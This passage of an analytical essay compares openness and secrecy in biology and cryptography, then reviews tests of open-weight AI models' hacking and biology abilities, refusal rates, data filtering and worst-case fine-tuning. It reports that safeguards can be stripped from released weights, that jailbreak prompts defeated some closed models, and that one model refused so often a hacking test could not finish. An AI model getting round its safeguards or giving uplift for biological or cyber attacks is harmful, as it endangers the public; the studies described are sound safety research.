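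The Windows result is only partly relevant to Cal.com. Anyone can buy Windows and take the program apart, but a company that runs its software on its own servers never has to give attackers a copy. Keeping its code secret can therefore hide more from both attackers and customers.

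## Publication and secrecy in biology and cryptography

Cascio expected the lesson of open source software to carry over to engineered diseases. COVID-19 nearly tested that idea, because scientists shared data on an unusual scale and volunteers lent more than a million computers and phones. Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, supports the case for openness better, since its experts have published and attacked one another's designs for decades. But in December 2026 two AI companies that had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography decided to keep their methods secret.

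### SARS and a plan for home computers

In the 2007 talk that IEET published, Cascio cited the response to SARS in support of openness. SARS, a lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and killed 774 people. The Chinese government said little for three months while the disease spread. In March 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked 11 laboratories in nine countries to search for the cause together. The laboratories compared results daily and identified a new coronavirus within about a month.

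Secrecy did harm in this case and sharing helped, as Cascio said. But the laboratories joined by invitation and exchanged results on a private website, which is closer to what Swire called information sharing than to open source. Health workers ended the outbreak by isolating patients, without a drug or vaccine. Isolation worked because people with SARS mostly infected others after they were visibly ill.

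In 2004 Cascio had proposed a more ambitious project, "CivilDefense@Home", in which millions of home computers would analyse data from the US government's air-quality monitors. The government was upgrading the monitors to detect germs, but analysing the samples took so much computing that it could run only a few monitors and look for only a few diseases. Under his plan, any biologist could download the data and work on a countermeasure. He modelled the project on Folding@home, whose volunteers let their computers simulate the movements of proteins.

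### The COVID-19 genome and the vaccine

Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the genome of the COVID-19 virus by 5 January 2020. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish such results, but on 11 January Zhang's colleague Edward Holmes posted the genome on a public website with Zhang's agreement. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". The table gives a timeline for the vaccine that the American company Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health.

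| Date | Step | What the open genome contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | The developers settle the vaccine's design | A great deal, since they needed no sample of the virus |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | Little, since Moderna had to make and check the doses |
| 27 July | A trial with 30,000 volunteers begins | Little |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise the vaccine | Little, since the trial had to run until enough volunteers fell ill |
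| End of 2021 | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries have had any COVID-19 vaccine | Little, since doses, factories and money were scarce |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days between the genome's release and the vaccine's authorisation, and every later step also had to wait for the release. A researcher in Beijing had sent a nearly identical sequence to an American database on 28 December 2019, but the submission lacked some technical details and the database never published it. If the database had published it immediately and every later step had moved forward by the same amount, vaccination would have started two weeks sooner, in a winter when COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day.

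Testing in the United States supports Cascio's distrust of central agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out faulty test kits in early February. Other laboratories could design their own tests from the public genome, but until 29 February regulators barred them from using these tests without prior authorisation.

Manufacturing was harder to open up. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but patents don't contain everything a manufacturer needs to know. In February 2022 the South African company Afrigen announced that it had made a laboratory copy of the vaccine from public information, without Moderna's help. By then Moderna's vaccine had been in use for more than a year, and the copy still had to go through trials.

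### Folding@home and the COVID Moonshot

Folding@home began working on the new coronavirus in late February 2020. Within a few months, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. By late March it could perform over a billion billion calculations a second, more than any single supercomputer of the time. The simulations showed how the spike protein opens and revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might attach.

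Cascio was right that volunteers could assemble enormous computing power in an emergency. But none of the pockets yielded a drug in time to affect the pandemic, because finding a promising pocket is only the start of drug development. Doctors in Wuhan, not home computers, detected the outbreak when they noticed patients with an unusual pneumonia. The volunteers also had little say in the research, because scientists chose the simulations, much as the organisers of decentralised AI projects choose the design and the data.

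The COVID Moonshot gave outsiders a larger role. In March 2020 British and Israeli scientists published data on molecules that attach to a protein the virus needs to reproduce, and the company PostEra invited chemists anywhere to propose better ones. People submitted more than 18,000 designs. The project used Folding@home's calculations to help choose among them, made and tested over 2,400 of the compounds, and published the results without patents.

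When the Moonshot team reported its work in *Science* in 2023, its best compounds had not reached human trials. Pfizer, working privately on the same protein, had first made the active ingredient of Paxlovid in July 2020 and obtained US authorisation in December 2021. Pfizer had far more money and could start from compounds it had designed after SARS, so this comparison doesn't show that closed research is faster in general. The Moonshot may have helped patients indirectly. According to the team, the Japanese company Shionogi used some of the open data to develop ensitrelvir, which Japan approved for emergency use in November 2022.

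### The 1918 influenza virus

A genome posted during a pandemic describes a danger that people already face, but in October 2005 scientists published the genome of a virus that had disappeared. This was the influenza of 1918, which killed roughly 50 million people. Researchers had recovered its genes from preserved tissue. A CDC team then rebuilt the virus and described it in *Science*, while *Nature* published the last part of the sequence.

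Supporters thought the work would show why the virus had been so deadly and help scientists recognise a similar one. Just before publication, the US government asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers, and the board unanimously supported releasing them in full. Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, who had disagreed in 2000 about whether to give up dangerous knowledge, jointly attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. They compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and wanted scientific organisations to limit such publications and governments to pay for a huge programme of defences.

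No known attack or outbreak has involved the rebuilt virus. The research also produced a reassuring result in 2010, when scientists found that the vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic protected mice from the 1918 virus. However, they could have learned this by sharing the virus among a few secure laboratories, so the result is a stronger argument for doing the research than for publishing the genome.

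### The H5N1 experiments

The 2011 dispute concerned laboratory-made forms of H5N1, a bird influenza, that might not have existed in nature. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza.

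In December 2011 the US advisory board recommended for the first time that journals leave out the details needed to repeat such experiments, because it feared that somebody might use them to cause a pandemic. Kawaoka replied that scientists needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that leaving them out would not stop a determined attacker. Thomas Inglesby and other biosecurity specialists thought the experiments were too dangerous to continue, partly because a virus might escape by accident.

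Influenza researchers paused the work in January 2012. The next month a WHO meeting of 22 people, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a working system for giving the details only to people who needed them. In March the US board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to reach that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

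Nobody has reported an attack based on either paper. Health agencies have used the findings to assess new strains of H5N1, though experts disagree about how much this has improved preparation. The pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and related viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review system. These later decisions were about whether to do the research. Keeping a paper secret can make deliberate copying less likely, but it doesn't prevent an accident in the laboratory that did the work.

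### Public designs and secret keys

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, argued in 1883 that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that each user can change, should need to be secret. Replacing a stolen key is quick, but replacing a design that thousands of people use may take years. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish the design, but the case for doing so is that a design deserves more trust after many skilled strangers have tried and failed to break it.

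IBM designed the US government's earlier encryption standard, DES, in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). Neither would explain some of the design choices, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. To earn more trust for the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a public competition in 1997. It accepted 15 designs, invited everyone to attack them, and reduced the list to five in 1999. In 2000 it chose the design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it made that design the standard.

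Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) described AES as having "barely a scratch" and named RC4, from 1987, as the most recent cipher to suffer a catastrophic break. RC4 was a company's trade secret until it leaked in 1994. This contrast favours the open competition, although the designers of AES also had another decade of research to learn from.

NIST used the same method to choose post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes a six-year competition that produced four designs in 2022. A month later, two researchers broke SIKE, a reserve candidate, in about an hour on a single-core computer. According to FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate's future uncertain, with second attack proposed*, NIST's Lily Chen called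 the attack a positive sign that researchers were taking the challenge seriously. The competition exposed the flaw before SIKE became a standard, but the scheme SIKE was based on had been public since 2011.

A public process can also fail because nobody acts on a warning. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in a NIST standard might contain a backdoor. After press reports in 2013 linked it to the NSA, NIST's *Cryptographic Standards Statement* said that the agency's "transparent, public process" was still in place. NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014.

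Openness suits a cryptographic competition because the designs protect almost nothing yet. If an attack succeeds, the designers may lose years of work, but NIST can choose another design. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model had greatly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. A method for attacking codes already in use is more like a method for making a virus, because it can do damage before a defence is in place.

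### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. An unreleased Claude model had found a way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had expected.

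A simplified calculation shows why this matters in theory. If *n* measures the size of a problem and an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. If the number of steps is instead *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, the same doubling raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps. The work for Claude's algorithm grows in the second way, but additional factors make it hopelessly slow at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of more than 20 cryptographers, estimated in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by combining more blocks, so this comparison doesn't directly apply to them.

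Anthropic had shown drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November, and to the US government. In its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said it was publishing the papers "so that others can test the work, find its limits", and improve future standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, and advised organisations to keep adopting post-quantum cryptography while NIST develops alternatives based on different mathematics.

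Publication let outsiders examine both the alarming and the reassuring results. The other three papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published proofs of the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When the researcher Yilei Chen posted an apparent attack on lattices without such a proof in April 2024, experts took eight days to find the mistake, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

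A checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes the real system. CircleID's *Two More Crypto Holes* (2017) reports that Wi-Fi's security protocol had a mathematical proof of correctness, but the proof did not cover everything an attacker could do. A serious flaw went unnoticed in billions of devices for 13 years.

Even two weeks of private review allowed rumours to spread that AI had broken the encryption behind banking and cryptocurrencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why outsiders like him had to reassure the public, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, had argued that uncertainty about what AI can break might drive people away from sound systems. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Peikert wanted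 laboratories to publish their failed attacks and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. CIRG also asked for failed attacks to be published, because an attack that fails after great effort is evidence that a system is strong.

### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

Five days after the lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected systems, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

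| | Lattice papers, 30 November | Withheld weaknesses, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Practical danger | None at the key sizes people use | Not an immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| What the companies released | Full papers and computer-checked proofs | A warning |
| What outsiders can check | The mathematics and the estimated cost of an attack | Very little |
| Advice | Continue moving to post-quantum cryptography | Move faster |

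The companies had a good reason to treat the two discoveries differently. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the withheld weaknesses, so users can protect themselves by switching to them without knowing what is wrong with the old systems. The switch is slow, so publishing the methods would leave users who had not yet switched open to attack for years. Vaccine designers in 2020, by contrast, needed the genome itself.

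Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and both acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Since the announcement, everyone else also knows that there is something to find. If a hostile group had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the same weakness, the chance that it had done so would be about 26 per cent after six months and 95 per cent after five years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's timetable gives organisations until 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST has promised a faster American timetable but has not yet given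 dates.

Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded. The attacker can store them and read them once there is a way to break the encryption.

The decision also leaves valuable knowledge with two companies and a government that collects foreign intelligence. The NSA has to protect American systems and break into foreign ones, so it has reason both to warn people about a weakness and to exploit it. It once kept a flaw in Windows secret for about five years. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and criminals used it the next month in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. In 2026 the government did call for faster upgrades. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to suspend their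 cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The public can't judge whether that request was mainly about safety, because it can't see what the companies found.

### Secrets that leave no trace

The COVID-19 genome shows that publication can speed up a biological defence, and WannaCry shows that a government can lose a dangerous secret. But a few famous cases can't show how often publication or secrecy works, because people remember them for their unusual results. They also overrepresent the failures of secrecy, since those become scandals and the successes may never be recorded.

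DES is a rare exception. Its unexplained design, which critics suspected of hiding a weakness, protected it against a powerful attack that IBM had discovered in 1974. IBM kept the attack secret at the NSA's request, and it stayed out of the open literature until academic researchers published it in 1990. Outsiders know that IBM found it first only because the people involved eventually told them, as IBM's Don Coppersmith did in 1994. The NSA also designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version since its release in 1998, so a closed organisation with enough experts can do good work.

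Secrecy can also hide harm. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. A count of known accidents made in 1985 would therefore have understated the danger of secret weapons research.

The absence of a disaster since the 1918 genome was published is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If publication had created a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of 21 years without one. At 13 per cent a year, that chance would be about 5 per cent. A very high annual risk is therefore unlikely, but 21 years is too short a period to tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

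## Tests and forecasts of the danger from open-weight models

There are few historical cases of dangerous publications, and most involve knowledge that only specialists could use. Researchers can test what an AI model can do around the time of its release, without waiting for a disaster. They have studied how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whether any safeguards survive publication, and how much AI helps people who lack expertise. The results are most detailed in cybersecurity. In biology, where the possible harm is greater, the evidence on real danger comes from a few trials and forecasts.

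### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the capability lag in cybersecurity. Its researchers tested two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed equally well.

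The models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

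The models also had to carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model of about the same age. Combining the two kinds of test, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had few networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep a long task going.

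The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts, but repetition doesn't help if the attack requires a step that the model can never do.

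AISI noted that it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned against applying its results to abilities in other areas, such as biology.

Several other groups have estimated the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same Z.ai model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's index of general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Epoch AI made a separate estimate for cybersecurity in October. The firm Lyptus Research rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mozilla did something similar with data from the research group METR, according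 to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 varied tests. The researcher Sebastian Raschka compared models on a fixed version of an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
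| CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
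| Raschka, in HeadTopics | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Models may score higher on public tests because the questions can end up in their training data, and developers may also train on similar problems to raise scores. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a public set of programming problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, they scored 42 and 78. The two tests covered different kinds of work, so secrecy may not fully explain why the gap was wider on the private one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

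*How far behind are open models* suggests another reason the lag looks larger on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Even tests of the same skill can give different estimates of how far behind an open-weight model is. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, with its own Mythos Preview on building attacks against known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this test the open-weight model was about four months behind. Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index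 puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind.

The lag also grows between open-weight releases. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open-weight model appears every four months and each is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release and averages four. A figure from release day therefore understates the usual lag.

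None of these methods is very precise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed since 2025, while Edwards and Emberson found a general gap slightly larger than the three months Epoch AI had measured in October 2025.

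### How much time a lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. When a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw, defenders can use it to search their own systems before attackers have an open-weight model that does the same without safeguards. If a hospital needs nine months to find and repair its flaws, and the lag is six months, it is exposed for three months. The developer could prevent this by giving the hospital access to the closed model three months before its public release. Project Glasswing tries to give invited organisations that extra time.

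Past lags between closed and open-weight models don't reliably predict future ones. The usual method measures the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models have matched, but defenders need to know how soon open-weight models will match today's closed ones. AISI cautioned that its July figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In the same article, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building working attacks. GLM-5.3 then nearly equalled Mythos on the Chrome test, so a defender who had counted on at least six months would have been late for that skill.

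However, a model's weights are of little use without the computers to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open-weight models small enough for a single server or chip score much lower than the largest ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A lone attacker with a home computer may therefore be several months behind one who can pay for a data centre. Renting the hardware removes this delay, but it costs money and creates a record that investigators might find.

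Developers can also add a short delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks allows some testing, but most organisations need longer to repair their systems. In biology, even the whole lag may be too short to prepare a defence.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

The French nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability but refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

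CAISI's results are more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But the model refused none of ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack without saying why. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. GLM-5.2's safeguards seemed to respond mainly to stated bad intentions. A request to exploit a flaw can come from a criminal or from a company testing its own network, and a model often can't distinguish the two.

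Whoever has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Tests of refusals therefore apply to the model as released. They show how much effort it would save a careless or unskilled person, but can't show that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Closed models have weaknesses too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that generally defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of those models can still fix these weaknesses for everyone.

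### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Keeping a model from ever learning the dangerous material might be a more durable protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. These models did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

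The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier methods, which try to make a finished model forget or refuse, generally fail within a few hundred steps when outsiders test them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said the improvement was about tenfold and called the result a proof of concept.

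The filters also removed many harmless documents, and larger models may learn more from the dangerous text the filters miss. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or paper that contains the answer, and current models can search the web for one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model without background knowledge would search less effectively, just as a person without it would, but they knew of no direct test. They also report that OpenAI found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why one attempt worked and another failed.

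Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity because much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus comes from a fairly distinct scientific literature, which a model doesn't need for writing software or legal letters. Hacking, however, draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Repairing a memory error requires understanding how memory errors happen, and finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Removing everything useful to an attacker would leave the model poor at both programming and defense. Even in biology, filtering removes some useful knowledge, since vaccine researchers also read about dangerous viruses.

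#### Modular training

Modular training is meant to avoid this loss by concentrating one kind of knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can include for approved users and leave out of a public release. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic called its modular training research with AE Studio promising but gave no results.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a related method. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia, steering what it learned about biology into chosen weights, which they then erased. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many further training steps as it did with a common method of making a finished model forget. Their method also worked better than filtering when some biology articles were mislabeled, because the model still tended to store what it learned from them in the chosen weights.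 The method may not work as well in a model thousands of times larger, and it has the same difficulty with hacking, where the dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from the rest.

#### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems. One is that nobody knows how much resistance to further training is enough. An attacker may find even thousands of training steps easy to run, so the main obstacle might be finding suitable data. Another is that a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, which no filter would catch.

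Some of the other problems concern the release itself. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers for a trial period, watching how people use it before releasing everything. But outsiders might reconstruct the missing part, and sending data to and from the servers makes the model slower. Researchers also want ways to recognise a model after people have modified and renamed it. This would help them trace where a harmful copy came from, but would do less to prevent harm.

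### Marginal risk and the burden of proof

Estimates of marginal risk, the danger that a release adds, depend on what researchers compare the model with. Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous project with a search engine, 2.8 per cent with the best open-weight model already available, and 3 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 1 percentage point compared with the search engine, but only 0.2 points compared with the older model.

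The second comparison is the right one for judging a single release, because nobody can withdraw the older model. But using it for every release can hide the build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warned about, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each raise the chance of success by 7 per cent would together nearly double it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer uses this approach. It compares the new model Beam with 12 existing open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on biology tests, and concludes that Beam has a "Limited" effect on the risk from biological weapons. On one test, the developer also scored only the answers that Beam did not refuse, which is useful because a refusal can hide an ability that a modified copy would have. But showing that Beam is no more dangerous than GLM-5.3 is reassuring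 only if GLM-5.3 was safe to release.

The two sides also disagree about which side should have to prove its case. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. The essay argues that society has other protections, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that restrictions are sure to do harm, because they leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Its assessment in August 2025 was that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages.

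SaferAI's Henry Papadatos disagrees and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Amodei is closer to the middle and wants tests to decide the question. AI Frontiers also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release. The dispute is therefore about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. A developer could then release the model if regulators have to show that it is dangerous, but would have to delay if the developer has to show that it is safe.

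Nobody can undo a release, so the case for delay is strong when the worst outcome is a pandemic, but much weaker when a model's worst plausible use is more convincing spam. The August 2025 judgement also needs regular revision, because open-weight models have since overtaken the models it concerned.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They reasoned that testing the model as released would understate the danger, so they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker would. For biology, they also let it browse the web.

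They then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for "High" risk in both fields, and found the altered model less capable. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not advance the state of the art among them by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

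This is a much stronger test than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was, as far as they knew, the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release. But the developer still made the final judgement, and it wanted to release the model and had set the threshold itself. The study is also of little use for judging later releases. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly above o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so a developer could no longer argue that the best open-weight models were weaker than o3.

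### Novices in the laboratory

Tests of models can't show whether a person would succeed with a model's help. The best evidence of that is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models.

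About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to show an effect by itself. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though chance could explain this difference too. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but AI could have done anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

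AI helped far more when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models answered about four times as accurately as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts without AI. The contrast supports Goertzel and Pitt's suggestion that dangerous people seldom turn published research into working technology. Written advice can explain why cells are dying, but a beginner still has to notice the problem and have the manual skill to fix it.

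The laboratory trial's results also become less relevant as models improve. It used models from the middle of 2025, and by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than any of the leading models of summer 2025 up to and including GPT-5. Later models may give better practical guidance, for instance by looking at photographs of an experiment. The trial tested only novices, so it can't measure how much AI would help an attacker with a biology degree, who may need help with just one difficult step.

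### What experts expect from AI and pandemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The experts estimated the yearly chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median estimates, with the ten-year risk if each yearly figure stayed the same.

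| Situation | Risk each year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI equals a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards in the last row included keeping AI models closed, protecting them against prompts that defeat refusals, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers. The experts expected the whole package to remove almost all of the added risk, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from closed models. DNA screening would also work against people who use open-weight models, because they still need to buy materials.

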